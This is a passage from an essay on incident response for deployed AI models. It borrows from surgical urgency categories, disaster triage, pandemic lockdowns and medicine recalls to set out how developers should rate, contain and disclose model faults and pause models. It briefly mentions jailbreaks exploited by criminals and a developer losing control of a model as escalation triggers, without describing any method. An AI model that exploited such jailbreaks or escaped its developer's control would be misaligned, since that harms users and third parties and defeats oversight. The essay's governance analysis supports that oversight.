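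The harm can also reach people who have never used the model, such as the staff of a hospital that attackers used the model to shut down, or voters who read propaganda it wrote. N in the formula then has to count everyone exposed, and the developer may have no record of them. Gomez and Machado (2026) tested a set of escalation rules against real AI incidents in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* They found that some state-run influence campaigns had left no signal in any developer's systems and were detected only by intelligence agencies and journalists. A pause may do nothing to stop the harm from spreading. If someone has used a model to help make a contagious pathogen, the outbreak will continue after the developer switches the model off.

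### The people at risk from waiting and from a pause

In surgery, the same patient usually faces both the risk of dying from the disease and the risk of dying during the operation. Adding an urgent case to the operating schedule also makes other patients wait, but that delay is a side effect of the operation.

With a deployed model, the risk of waiting and the risk of pausing often fall on different people. If criminals are using a jailbreak to attack hospitals, delay endangers those hospitals' patients, while a pause hurts customers who have done nothing wrong. Choosing the option with the smaller total harm may therefore be unfair. Suppose a pause would spare 10 strangers a day and harm 9 users. The pause is only narrowly better by that count, but someone might favour it more strongly because the users chose the product, benefited from it and could have arranged a fallback, while the strangers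 had no say. This is a good argument when the users are a company's customers, but a weaker one when they are callers to a crisis line, who didn't choose the model that answers them.

A pause also affects every user at once, so the harm from pausing grows with the number of users, as does the harm from running the faulty model. Let q be the chance that a day without the model harms a user. A full pause then harms N × q people a day, and running the faulty model harms N × p. If only users are at risk and exposure is steady, pausing is better whenever p is greater than q, whatever the number of users. With 10 million users and p at one in a million, the faulty model harms 10 people a day. A pause reduces that to 5 if q is one in two million, but raises it to 20 if q is two in a million. A developer with 1,000 users should make the same choice in each case. The larger developer does far more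 harm if it chooses wrongly, so it has more reason to decide quickly and to find out what p and q are.

A fault that spreads can come to do more harm than a pause. If q is two in a million and exposure to the fault doubles daily, the fault harms 10 people on the first day, 20 on the second and 40 on the third, while a pause would harm 20 every day. By the third day, the pause is clearly better. If pausing would also stop the technique from spreading, it may be worth doing on the first day, even though the pause would do more harm than the fault that day.

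US health agencies made a decision of this kind in April 2021, over a harm that appeared to affect about one person in a million. On 13 April, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare and severe type of blood clot among recipients. More than 6.8 million doses had been given by then. The pause ended on 23 April (CDC, 2021).

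By then there were 15 confirmed cases. Symptoms had started 6 to 15 days after vaccination, so some of the added cases probably came from doses given before the pause. A developer that counts only the harm it can already see will underestimate p in the same way. All 15 patients were women aged 18 to 59, so the average risk across everyone vaccinated hid a higher risk in one group. The agencies concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks for all adults and resumed use with a warning. The pause had given them time to tell doctors how to recognise the clots, which need unusual treatment. The pause was easier to justify because Americans could get other Covid-19 vaccines in the meantime.

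### Partial pauses and staged changes

A developer can often block only the affected uses instead of pausing the model for everyone. Suppose the 10 daily harms all fall on the 2% of users who ask about medicines. A full pause, with q at two in a million, would harm 20 people a day. Blocking only the questions about medicines would harm 0.4 people a day, if those 200,000 users lose no more than the average user. But the people most at risk from a fault may also be the ones who most need the model, and some of these users will have nobody else to ask. If q for this group is 60 in a million, the block would harm 12 people a day, slightly more than the 10 harmed by the fault.

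Keeping the model on only for approved customers works in the opposite way, because it protects those with the highest q, such as emergency services. But it doesn't help a customer whose own copy of the model is faulty.

Staged releases limit how many people a new fault can reach, but they often miss rare faults. A developer that gives an update to 1% of its 10 million users for three days exposes 100,000 people each day. If a fault harms one user in a million per day, the chance that it harms anyone during the trial is about 26%, so the trial will probably end without incident and the developer will release the fault to everyone. Staging works better against common faults, such as the crash in CrowdStrike's update.

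Staging a repair also has a drawback, because users waiting for it remain exposed to the fault. If the developer gives the fix to another tenth of users each day, starting today, the old fault will harm 45 people before the last group gets it. If the steps are an hour apart, it will harm about two. Hourly steps are a reasonable compromise in an emergency, since they still give engineers a chance to notice if the fix breaks something obvious.

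### Mass-casualty triage

Surgery may be the wrong branch of medicine to borrow from. After a train crash or a bombing, rescuers have to sort many patients at once, and *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008) describes how their aim shifts from the best outcome for each patient to the best outcome for the greatest number. Some triage systems have an "expectant" category for people who are unlikely to survive with the resources available, and rescuers treat others first. Ordinary surgical categories don't provide for that decision.

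Because help is scarce, over-triage (assigning a case too urgent a category) harms other patients. *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* explains that it uses up resources that could have done more good elsewhere. A review cited in *Mass Casualty Triage* found a nearly linear relation between over-triage and poor outcomes. Over-triage is also common. When rescuers used START, a widely used sorting method, after a 2002 train crash in the United States, they over-triaged 65 of the 132 patients and under-triaged 3.

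A developer with several faults and one team of engineers has the same problem. If scale makes every fault look like an emergency, the team will often work on the wrong one. The developer can also copy a step from SALT, the triage guideline that *Mass Casualty Triage* proposes. Rescuers using SALT carry out life-saving measures, such as controlling heavy bleeding, before they assign a category, provided that the measures are quick and the rescuers have the training and supplies. Similarly, an engineer could switch off file deletion before deciding on the fault's tier.

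Mass-casualty triage fails as a model here because it sorts people, while a developer has to sort faults. Crash victims have separate injuries, so a rescuer who treats one has less time for the next, but a developer can protect all users with a single repair. Triage also offers no guidance on harm that spreads or on the harm a pause does to unaffected users, because crash victims' injuries don't spread to bystanders and treating them doesn't require stopping trains across the country.

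### Outbreak control

Public health officials do have to deal with growth, and a lockdown, like a pause, restricts many people who would never have come to harm. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* modelled how many people would have died in England's first wave of Covid-19 if the lockdown had started at a different time.

| Start of the lockdown | Estimated deaths by 1 July 2020 | Plausible range |
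|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Locking down a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 first-wave deaths, and locking down a week later would have led to another 84,200. The doubling formula predicts this asymmetry. The ranges are wide, and in the model an earlier lockdown could also have led to a larger second wave, so the first-wave figures may overstate the benefit of acting earlier.

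Early action can also shorten the pause. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimated that if England had introduced both voluntary distancing and the lockdown a week earlier, confirmed cases by 1 June would have been 74% lower and the lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown unnecessary (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Surgery has no close parallel to this effect, but for a developer it is the best argument for a quick, narrow restriction on a jailbreak that is starting to spread, because the alternative may be a full pause a few days later.

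The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also criticises the UK's four governments for starting the lockdown with no plan for ending it, and for giving too little thought to the harm it would do to vulnerable people. A developer that pauses a model should likewise know what would justify restoring it.

Outbreak control also shows how the two kinds of harm fall on different people. *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a model in which starting protective measures two weeks later reduced unemployment by 2% and raised deaths by 50%. The people who kept their jobs were often not the ones who died. But when people in the model were very afraid of infection, the delay raised both deaths and unemployment, because they stopped spending even without the measures. Similarly, if customers leave an AI system they no longer trust, keeping it running may help them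 less than the developer expects.

The comparison with an epidemic is wrong for most faults, though. A misread date format doesn't pass from one user to another, so treating it as contagious would lead to needless pauses. Unlike a government facing a virus, a developer that still hosts its model can stop the exposure within minutes and repair the cause, so it rarely needs a restriction as broad or as long as a lockdown.

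### Recalls of medicines and vehicles

Medicine recalls are the closest parallel to a model fault, because one manufacturing error can affect every pack in a batch. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) sets out its recall classes in *A Guide to Defective Medicinal Products* (2026), and the trade publication TM Magazine lists the time limits for them.

| Class | Risk from the defect | Time to act |
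|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death or disability | Immediately, day or night |
| 2 | Harm that is not serious or life-threatening | 48 hours |
| 3 | Unlikely to harm patients | 5 days |
| 4 | No threat to patients, or a defect in a medicine too scarce to recall | Use with caution |

A medicines recall can cover a single batch. MHRA's *Class 2 Medicines Recall, EL(26)A/33* (2026), issued in July, gave pharmacies and wholesalers 48 hours to act on one batch of a liquid penicillin. MHRA's *Class 3 Medicines Recall, EL(26)A/08* (2026), issued in February, allowed five days for one batch of a laxative. Other batches of both medicines stayed on sale. The closest equivalent for a developer is to withdraw one version of a model and leave the others running.

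The MHRA also decides whether to recall a medicine from wholesalers only, from pharmacies as well, or from patients too. It rarely recalls medicines from patients for Class 2 and 3 defects, and it warns that doing so may put them at more risk than continuing the treatment. Even for a Class 1 defect, a patient-level recall may be wrong if there is no alternative medicine. Community Pharmacy England's *MHRA Class 2 Medicines Recall* describes a recall of baclofen, a muscle relaxant. Pharmacies had to stop supplying the affected batches at once, but patients were to keep taking what they had, because stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. Similarly, an AI developer could close a faulty model to new customers while existing customers move to a fallback.

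Vehicle recalls often work similarly. Owners can usually keep driving until a garage has fitted the new part, unless the fault is so dangerous that the manufacturer tells them to stop.

A recall also takes effect more slowly than a pause. A patient with a half-full bottle of a recalled drug and the owner of a recalled car can both keep using what they have for a while. When a developer pauses a hosted model, all its users lose access at once unless the developer has planned a gradual withdrawal. A pause is therefore far more effective than a recall, but also harder on people who depend on the product.

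The recall classes share a weakness with the CVSS scores for software flaws. They are based mainly on how bad the harm could be, and their definitions don't include how many people are exposed or whether that number is growing. This matters less for medicines because a batch has a fixed size. A developer that used the classes unchanged could rank a mild fault reaching 100 million people below a severe one reaching 10.

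### Changes to the tier table

None of the three alternatives can replace the surgical tiers, though each reveals a part of the table that works for one patient but not for many users.

| Part of the table | Problem with many users | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Test for an emergency | With enough users, almost any fault "could" cause serious harm in the next hour | Estimate the serious, irreversible harms expected in the next hour, count people who never used the model, and compare the total with a limit set in advance |
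| Time to containment | Up to three days is safe only if the harm is steady | If exposure is growing, contain the fault within one doubling time |
| Evidence for an urgent fault | Staff may be unable to reproduce a one-in-a-million failure | Also accept a cluster of similar reports or a rise above the normal rate |
| Moving between tiers | A fault can become more urgent without changing | Review the tier whenever the number of exposed people grows sharply |
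| Choice of measure | The table doesn't record who would be harmed | List who is at risk from waiting, who is at risk from a pause, and who must keep access |

The change to the evidence rule follows from a weakness that Gomez and Machado found in existing rules for AI incidents. Rules that respond only to single incidents can miss harm that appears only as a pattern, such as psychological harm across many users. Gomez and Machado recommend grouping related incidents and agreeing on a normal rate for harms that are always present. Without a normal rate for comparison, OpenAI's 0.15% could mean that a model is failing or that many unhappy people use it.

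A developer has to use judgement to set the threshold for an emergency, and might choose an expected 0.1 serious and irreversible harms an hour. The fault with 10 million users would exceed that threshold, because it would cause about 0.4 such harms an hour. With 1 million users, the same fault would cause about 0.04 an hour and count as urgent. Each death in a large disaster counts separately, so a 1-in-10,000 chance that the next hour leads to 10,000 deaths equals one expected death and would also be an emergency.

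Some dangers are too hard to estimate for this to work. Gomez and Machado want international escalation to begin immediately, before anyone confirms harm, if a model has helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone has stolen its weights, or if the developer has lost control of it. In these cases there is little time to intervene, and no single organisation can see the whole risk. A developer could use the same list and treat anything on it as an emergency without first estimating the danger.

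One drawback of a fixed limit is that someone who uses a small company's model gets a slower response than someone who uses a large company's model with the same fault, although each faces the same risk. This is partly addressed by the fact that the tier sets only the latest time for containment. If switching off a feature takes a minute and harms nobody, the small company should do it at once, whatever the tier. The limit matters when acting fast causes other problems, for example because the only engineer has to drop another repair. The company should then compare how many people each fault is harming, and a fault that affects few users may have to wait.

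## Who assigns the category, and how often it is wrong

A limit on expected harm works only if whoever applies it estimates the harm honestly. In British surgery, that person is the consultant who will perform the operation. NCEPOD says the consultant should choose the category when deciding to operate, and give it to the theatre coordinator at booking so that the coordinator can place the patient correctly in the queue. The surgeon and the anaesthetist should agree on it. Staff record it in the theatre's computer system and the patient's notes, and nobody should alter it later to match the list the patient is on.

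The consultant has examined the patient and knows the disease, which is a good reason to let the consultant assign the category. But the consultant also wants an operating theatre, and a more urgent category is the way to get one. A developer rating a fault in its own model also knows more than anyone else and has a stake in the rating, though it usually benefits from a lower one.

### How often patients reach theatre on time

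The best British figures come from the audit of emergency laparotomies. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Tenth Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* (2025) covers 23,560 patients admitted to hospitals in England and Wales between April 2023 and April 2024. The College's *Median intervals between decision to operate and arrival in theatre* shows how many of the non-elective admissions reached theatre on time, counting from the decision to operate.

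| Category and time limit | Patients | In theatre on time |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, under 2 hours | 1,994 | 71% |
| Urgent, 2 to 6 hours | 7,721 | 83.4% |
| Urgent, 6 to 18 hours | 6,024 | 75.8% |
| Expedited, over 18 hours | 2,689 | No target |

The patients with the least time to spare were late most often. A late patient isn't necessarily in the wrong category, though, and these figures don't make clear how much harm the lateness did. Clinical teams also reported to the audit whether their patient had a clinically relevant delay in getting to theatre. According to the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Delay to theatre access by NCEPOD Urgency*, they reported one in only 4.5% of immediate cases, although 29% had missed the two-hour target. The 4.5% includes some elective admissions, but too few to explain the gap. Many of these patients may have been able to wait safely for longer than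 two hours, or teams may be lenient when they judge their own delays. The possibility of leniency is also a reason to be cautious when a developer reports that its slow response did no harm.

A bigger problem is that the time limit for each category starts at the decision to operate. The Royal College of Anaesthetists reports that among patients with the most time-critical suspected conditions, only 8.4% reached theatre within six hours of arriving at the hospital, and three-quarters took more than 10.2 hours. Much of that time must have passed before anyone chose a category. The wait also varied with which team saw the patient first. Patients under general surgeons typically reached theatre 19 hours after arrival, while those under general medicine took 66 hours. Some of the medical patients may have become surgical cases only later, but the college still advises hospitals to look for avoidable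 delays in this group.

A developer could have the same problem. It might contain every emergency within an hour of classifying it as one, yet leave users exposed for a week beforehand while the first complaints sit with customer support. It should measure its response time from the arrival of the first credible report.

### Disagreement about urgency

The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) reported that on 30 June 2006, 9.4% of patients on elective surgery waiting lists in New South Wales were in Category 1, the most urgent elective category, compared with 1.9% in Victoria. The need for early surgery is unlikely to differ fivefold between neighbouring states, so the states were almost certainly using the categories differently. As a result, nobody could fairly compare their waiting times.

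In 2011 an expert panel asked for national definitions, and the AIHW and the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons submitted a set in December 2012. The two bodies left the choice of category with the treating clinician but added that the availability of hospital or surgeon resources must not influence it. They also proposed simpler, time-based definitions and wanted clinicians to see how their use of the categories compared with other people's.

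The Australian package includes a list of the usual category for each common procedure, to be drawn up by the surgical specialties. NCEPOD rejects fixed lists because the same operation can belong in any category. The two positions differ less than they appear to, because clinicians can depart from the "usual" category. A developer could give its engineers similar defaults, such as treating a fault that deletes customers' data as an emergency unless someone shows that the data are recoverable. The AIHW expected the revised Australian definitions, which took effect on 1 July 2015, to make the states' figures more comparable, but this does not show that they did.

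Individual doctors disagree as well. Vernooij, Roovers and colleagues (2024), in *An interrater reliability analysis of preoperative mortality risk calculators*, had five anaesthetists enter the details of 34 high-risk elective patients into three risk calculators. Their agreement on the urgency of the procedure was very poor, at 0.17 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This score probably exaggerates the problem, because all the patients were elective, and this kind of score can be low when nearly every case belongs in the same category, even if the raters usually agree. Some of the disagreement was also due to careless form-filling, since the anaesthetists scored only 0.79 even for the patients' ages.

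Doctors agreed more in a Swedish survey that used a wider range of cases. In *Surveying prioritisation for emergency surgery*, Junus, Svedung-Wettervik and colleagues (2026) asked 233 doctors to prioritise 22 invented patients. The specialties gave similar answers for most patients but differed on a few, such as a teenager with a suspected twisted ovary, whom anaesthetists rated as more urgent than gynaecologists did.

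### Raising the category to get a theatre

In the same survey, 69% of the doctors thought that other specialties gave their own patients too much priority. The test cases didn't support this. Junus and colleagues found no case that the responsible specialty rated as more urgent than the others did, and when doctors had to rank several urgent patients, they tended to put their own lower. But no real patients were waiting for a theatre slot, and the researchers acknowledge that the doctors may have wanted to look fair.

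Doctors sometimes raise a patient's category on purpose. For *They Are Not Going to Be Happy* (2026), Mos, de Graaff and colleagues interviewed six physicians at a Dutch academic hospital and spent 18 hours watching its planners draw up surgical schedules. The hospital uses urgency scores from A to K. One physician described sometimes thinking, "I want to help this patient; I assign a higher urgency score". Another had given a high score to a patient who kept telephoning everyone. The study was small, and the researchers chose most of the departments because patients there waited longer than their scores allowed, so it can't show how common the practice is. At Auckland Hospital, where a points score helped decide who got elective surgery at all, the scores of about half the surgeons showed signs of inflation between 1999 and 2002. *A model to prioritize access to elective surgery* reports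 that some inflation of urgency ratings probably occurred in Italy despite measures to prevent it.

Some of this is a reasonable response to a bad system. In comments on the national definitions, the Australian Medical Association said that in some regions, surgery in the lowest category almost never happens. A surgeon there who rates a patient accurately may be denying them the operation. Better definitions won't help much, because the surgeon already understands the category. The hospital has to make sure that patients in the lowest category eventually get their surgery. Similarly, if an AI company's elective fixes never reach a release, its engineers will probably learn to call everything urgent.

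Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore uses rules that make it harder to inflate a case's urgency. *Protocol for Urgent and Emergent Cases* (Ahmed, Zygourakis and colleagues, 2019) describes five levels, with maximum waits of 1, 2, 6, 12 and 24 hours. After booking a case, a surgeon may ask to change its level only if the patient's condition has changed. If an urgent patient can't get a theatre in time, the hospital first delays a suitable elective case from the same surgical service. An inflated rating is therefore likely to inconvenience the surgeon's own colleagues, who are well placed to object. Service chiefs also get monthly reports on waiting times.

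The average wait from booking to theatre fell from 193 minutes in 2015 to 82 in 2017. Over those years, the most urgent level stayed at 21% or 22% of cases, so surgeons were not gradually moving more patients into it. But the percentages would also have stayed steady if surgeons had overstated urgency by the same amount every year. The study also had no comparison hospital and no data from before the rules.

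### The errors trauma systems accept

Under-triage, the opposite of over-triage, puts a case in a less urgent category than it needed. In trauma care, an over-triaged patient goes to a major trauma centre with injuries that a local hospital could have treated, while an under-triaged patient goes to a local hospital that may not be able to save them. The American College of Surgeons has long used a target of no more than 5% under-triage and accepts 25% to 35% over-triage to meet it.

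Trauma systems tolerate more over-triage than under-triage because under-triage usually does more harm. Suppose missing an emergency does nine times as much harm as treating an ordinary case as an emergency. Among ten cases that each have a 10% chance of being an emergency, one will be an emergency on average. Treating all ten as emergencies would then cause nine false alarms, which together do as much harm as missing the one emergency. Staff should therefore choose the emergency category whenever the chance is above 10%. Most cases near that threshold will be false alarms, so a high rate of over-triage can result from good decisions.

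The laparotomy audit suggests how high the rate can be. It uses a second classification, from the Royal College of Surgeons, whose "immediate" group is much broader than NCEPOD's and includes suspected sepsis, perforated bowel and strangulated hernias. Before surgery, doctors predicted that 70.1% of patients had a condition in this group, but surgeons' findings during the operation put only 37.6% there. At least 46% of the predictions were therefore not confirmed. Not all of those were mistakes, since surgeons can't see sepsis the way they can see a hole in the bowel. The Royal College of Anaesthetists nonetheless advises doctors to assume, until proven otherwise, that patients with common surgical symptoms and even slightly abnormal vital signs or test results need urgent treatment.

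How much over-triage an AI developer should accept depends on what the emergency tier requires. The developer can accept many false alarms if each one means waking two engineers and switching off one feature for an hour, but not if each one means pausing a model that people depend on. This is another reason to choose the tier and the measure separately.

Under-triage is harder for a developer to count. Suppose a company gets 10,000 reports a year, 20 of which describe real emergencies, and staff file 10 of those 20 as ordinary. Only 0.1% of the reports filed as ordinary are misfiled, but the company has missed half of its emergencies. A reviewer who rechecked 100 ordinary reports at random would have about a 90% chance of finding none of them. A better method would be to start from every serious harm that came to light, find the first report of it, and check which tier staff gave that report.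 The audit does something similar when it compares doctors' predictions with surgeons' findings. This method won't reveal harms that nobody traced to the model.

### Why a developer may rate its own faults too low

Surgeons rarely cause the diseases they treat, but a developer has usually caused the fault it is rating, by training or updating the model. A high rating is therefore partly an admission of responsibility. The developer also holds the usage logs, so a low rating is hard for anyone else to challenge. A pause costs the developer revenue, while much of the harm may fall on people who have never paid it.

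Suppose a fault does $5 million of harm a day and a pause would cost the developer $2 million a day in lost sales. If the pause harms nobody else, pausing is clearly right. But if the developer expects to bear only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it will compare $1 million with $2 million and leave the model running. Staff can bring this about without being dishonest, just by asking for a little more evidence before they believe bad news.

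This argument rests on incentives, and there seem to be no published figures on how often developers under-rate their own faults. Some people have an incentive to over-rate faults. An outside researcher gets more credit for a severe finding than a trivial one, and an engineer on a safety team may need a high rating to get other teams to help, much as a surgeon needs one to get an operating theatre. A company might even exaggerate a dangerous ability because it makes the model look more capable. When a developer and an outsider disagree about a rating, as happened over the jailbreak of Fable 5, either could be wrong in the direction that suits them.

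Public documents don't give outsiders much to check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. The plan sets out how staff decide whether the event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams need to know. Response teams contain the incident if necessary and investigate its cause, scope and impact, and longer-term fixes follow. The company also decides whether it must report the incident to the authorities.

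This sequence is sensible and separates containment from repair. But OpenAI's description of the plan gives no severity levels, no criteria for choosing between them and no time limits. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company rated an incident correctly by its own standards, or whether it responded in time. They can't count on a review of the rating either, because the company says only that it "may" hold a retrospective "if needed".

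OpenAI publishes much more about how it rates a model's abilities. For cyberattacks, for instance, the framework describes three tiers and gives examples of each. The company also reports treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is deliberate over-triage, and a similar rule for incidents would work against the incentive to rate them low.

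An attacker who knows exactly what triggers a response can try to stay below that threshold. This could justify keeping a monitoring system's settings secret, but it is a weak reason to withhold the names of the levels or the number of hours the company allows itself for each.

### Checks on the developer's rating

If surgeons tend to rate urgency too high and developers too low, they need opposite checks. Johns Hopkins restricts all changes of level, which mostly affects surgeons who want to move a patient up. A developer should let any engineer raise a fault's tier but require new evidence to lower it. Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale includes part of this rule, since its assessors may raise a provisional level but not lower it.

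A rule like that has two weaknesses. The developer chooses the starting scores, so it can still get a low result by setting them low. The rule also pushes ratings up when many people review them. If three reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of raising a fault's rating by mistake, about 27% of ratings will end up too high. Too many false emergencies would make engineers slower to respond to real ones. So the developer needs a way to lower a rating, provided that it keeps the original on record and writes down what changed.

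Round-the-clock intake of reports, which Anthropic is setting up for jailbreaks, shortens the delay before anyone chooses a tier. The laparotomy figures suggest that this delay can be longer than everything that follows it. But faster intake only helps if the important reports reach the new team. A hospital that uses a chatbot will probably complain to the company that sold it the chatbot, which may be two contracts away from the model's developer. Faster intake also doesn't reduce bias, because the developer's own staff still decide what the report means.

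Published times to containment would let outsiders compare companies, as the audit lets them compare hospitals, but they can mislead if the developer controls the categories. Suppose a developer has ten emergencies and contains six of them within the hour. If it later refiles the other four as urgent, it can report that it contained every emergency on time, and the four will count as urgent faults contained promptly. NCEPOD's rule against changing a patient's category to match the list is meant to prevent this. A developer should therefore publish the original tier, any changes to it, and the time from the first credible report to containment.

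Publishing has more effect when somebody acts on the results. The audit names hospitals whose death rates are unusually high after adjusting for how ill their patients were, and two of the 167 hospitals analysed had to undergo a formal review. AI companies have too few serious incidents for statistics like these, so an account of each incident would be more useful than an average. Hospitals submitted only 72.5% of eligible operations to the audit, which the organisers know because they can estimate how many operations took place. Nobody has a comparable estimate for faults in AI models, so a company may have few incidents on record because its models are safe or because its records are poor.

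Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access like that of employees, and compared the assessors to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

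Access alone may not change much, though. Bank examiners can also look at a firm's internal records, but they work for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices. An assessor invited by the developer may have no power except to publish. Publication may deter a company from underrating faults in future, but a report published a month after the incident is too late for the people the fault harmed. The assessor's remit also matters, because an assessor assigned to study deception in new models may never see a complaint about drug doses.

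### Whether outsiders can judge quickly enough

The main objection to giving outsiders more power is that they don't know enough to judge a fault within an hour. NCEPOD gives the decision to the surgeon who knows the patient, which supports this objection. Vernooij and colleagues found that five qualified anaesthetists disagreed about urgency even though they worked from the same notes and had no deadline. An assessor who gets a call at 3 a.m. about an unfamiliar system might choose the top tier to be safe, or accept what the engineers say. The Dutch planners relied on their physicians in much the same way, and one told Mos and colleagues, "I am not medically trained, so I trust what the physician tells me".

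The objection is right about the first hour, when the engineer on duty should choose the tier and start containment without waiting for approval. But the developer needn't have the last word. An outside assessor could have the power to raise the tier at any time, and the developer could need the assessor's agreement to lower it. A slow assessor would then delay only the return to a less urgent tier. Some engineers would work longer than necessary, but a harmful pause wouldn't last longer, because the developer could still replace it with a narrower measure while the fault stayed in the emergency tier.

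Outsiders also know things the developer doesn't. An engineer can see from the logs how often a medical chatbot recommended a particular dose, but may need a pharmacist to say whether that dose would kill someone.

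## Acting without consent or notice

The urgency category affects what a surgeon may do as well as how soon. Before an ordinary operation, the surgeon explains the procedure, its risks and the alternatives, and goes ahead only with the patient's informed consent. An unconscious patient with a ruptured aorta can't consent, but the law lets the surgeon operate anyway. A developer that pauses a model in the middle of the night also acts without asking the people affected, so it matters whether a similar exception covers the pause.

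### The emergency exception to consent

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US federal appeals court said that a doctor may treat without consent if the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide, and if the harm from not treating is imminent and outweighs the harm the treatment might cause. The doctor should still try to reach a relative if there is time.

The patient must also not have refused. In *Malette v. Shulman*, which Ontario's Court of Appeal decided in 1990, a woman arrived at hospital unconscious after a car crash, carrying a card that said she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood. The doctor gave her blood because he thought she would die without it. She recovered, sued him and won $20,000.

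Two Canadian cases show how far the exception goes. In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found a diseased testicle and removed it, judging that it endangered the patient's life. The court sided with the surgeon because putting off the removal would have been unreasonable. In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a doctor performing a caesarean found tumours in the wall of the uterus and tied the woman's fallopian tubes because another pregnancy would be dangerous. The doctor was liable because the danger would arise only if she became pregnant again, so she could have decided for herself after waking up.

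So the exception depends on urgency, not severity, and it applies only when the patient can't answer. A man with a twisted testicle may have very little time, but he is awake, so the surgeon has to ask him.

### Whose consent matters for a deployed model

The incapacity condition fits a deployed model badly because its users are able to give or refuse consent. The developer doesn't ask them because there may be ten million of them, collecting their answers would take days, and one of them may be the attacker, who could block a pause or change if every user had to agree.

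Users also have a weaker claim than patients, because a surgeon who operates without consent cuts into somebody's body, while a developer that pauses a model stops running a program on its own computers. Users' claims against the developer rest on a contract, a promise or their dependence on the service. A claim based on dependence can be strong, as it is for callers to a crisis line, but most users of a writing assistant don't have such a strong claim.

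If a fault harms only the person using the model, the developer can sometimes ask for consent with an on-screen warning, which engineers can add quickly and which lets each user decide whether to carry on. A warning would work for a travel planner that gets train times wrong, but much less well for a chatbot that recommends dangerous doses, because people who need to ask it about doses probably can't tell which answers are wrong.

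Businesses built on the model can consent for themselves but not for their own customers, to whom they may have made promises. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies after the June 2026 export order to check their customer commitments, data-handling restrictions and validation procedures before moving work to another model. A business that gets no notice has to make these checks while its product is down.

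Pausing a model without consent should be compared with leaving it on, which exposes third parties to harm without their consent. The surgical exception doesn't cover protecting third parties, since it allows treatment without consent only for the patient's own good.

The rule about refusals applies in part to deployed AI systems. Suppose a hospital tells the developer in writing never to cut off its note-taking tool without calling first. If a fault endangers only the hospital's own work, the developer has a good reason to respect the instruction, though the hospital is speaking for patients who may not know about it. If the fault lets attackers reach other hospitals, the instruction shouldn't bind the developer, because it then puts others at risk, unlike the card in *Malette*, which concerned only the life of the woman who carried it.

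### Permission by contract

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to use their contracts to get permission to restrict a model before anything goes wrong. This is partly to make a hard decision easier. They list reputational, financial and legal risks among the reasons a company may hesitate to restrict its own model, and a clause that permits the restriction reduces the legal risk.

British surgery has a close equivalent. On the standard NHS consent form, the patient accepts that the surgeon will carry out procedures beyond those described only if they are necessary to save the patient's life or prevent serious harm to their health. The form also leaves space to list procedures the patient doesn't want without further discussion. A contract for an AI model could have the same two parts:

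- the developer may restrict, roll back or pause the model without notice if waiting would risk serious harm;
- the customer names the functions it can't do without, the fallback for each, and a person who answers the phone at night.

The second part takes more work and provides most of the benefit. In a scenario described by O'Brien and colleagues, a company brings back an hourly cap and notifies customers by email and through the API portal. It also contacts safety-critical customers it has not already exempted to discuss fallbacks, which it can do only if it knows who they are.

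Many commercial terms already let a provider suspend access for security or legal reasons. A broader clause that let the developer change anything at any time would cover every emergency, but also every non-urgent change. Hardly anyone reads such terms, so a customer's signature is weak evidence of what they would accept.

EU consumer law limits clauses like that. Under a 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company may change a service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised only if the contract gives a valid reason and the company clearly tells the consumer about the change. If the change leaves the consumer noticeably worse off, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can usually cancel free of charge within 30 days. The directive doesn't protect businesses, so a company that builds on someone else's model has to negotiate its own protection.

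### Containment without notice

Applied to a deployed AI system, the surgical limit roughly means that the developer may contain a fault without notice but may never make a permanent change without it. When an agent is deleting customers' files, the developer should switch off deletion first and write to customers afterwards. It shouldn't use the emergency to retire the model, raise the price or release a new personality it had planned for next month, just as a surgeon shouldn't tie the woman's tubes because her abdomen is already open.

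But the court allowed the removal of a testicle, which is permanent. Both Canadian decisions depended on whether the step could wait until the patient woke up. A permanent repair to a model can occasionally be too urgent to wait. If every earlier version has the same fault and no filter stops it, the only safe model may be a retrained one, and customers who have no fallback may need it that day. The developer should still tell them what has changed, since the repaired model may behave differently in ways that matter to them.

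In practice a developer can nearly always wait, because it controls both versions. It can keep the old weights, leave a restriction in place while customers test the repair, and lift the restriction if it was a mistake. The more likely abuse is that the developer never lifts a temporary restriction. If a feature switched off in an emergency is still off a year later, the developer has in effect removed it without giving customers the notice that a planned removal would have required.

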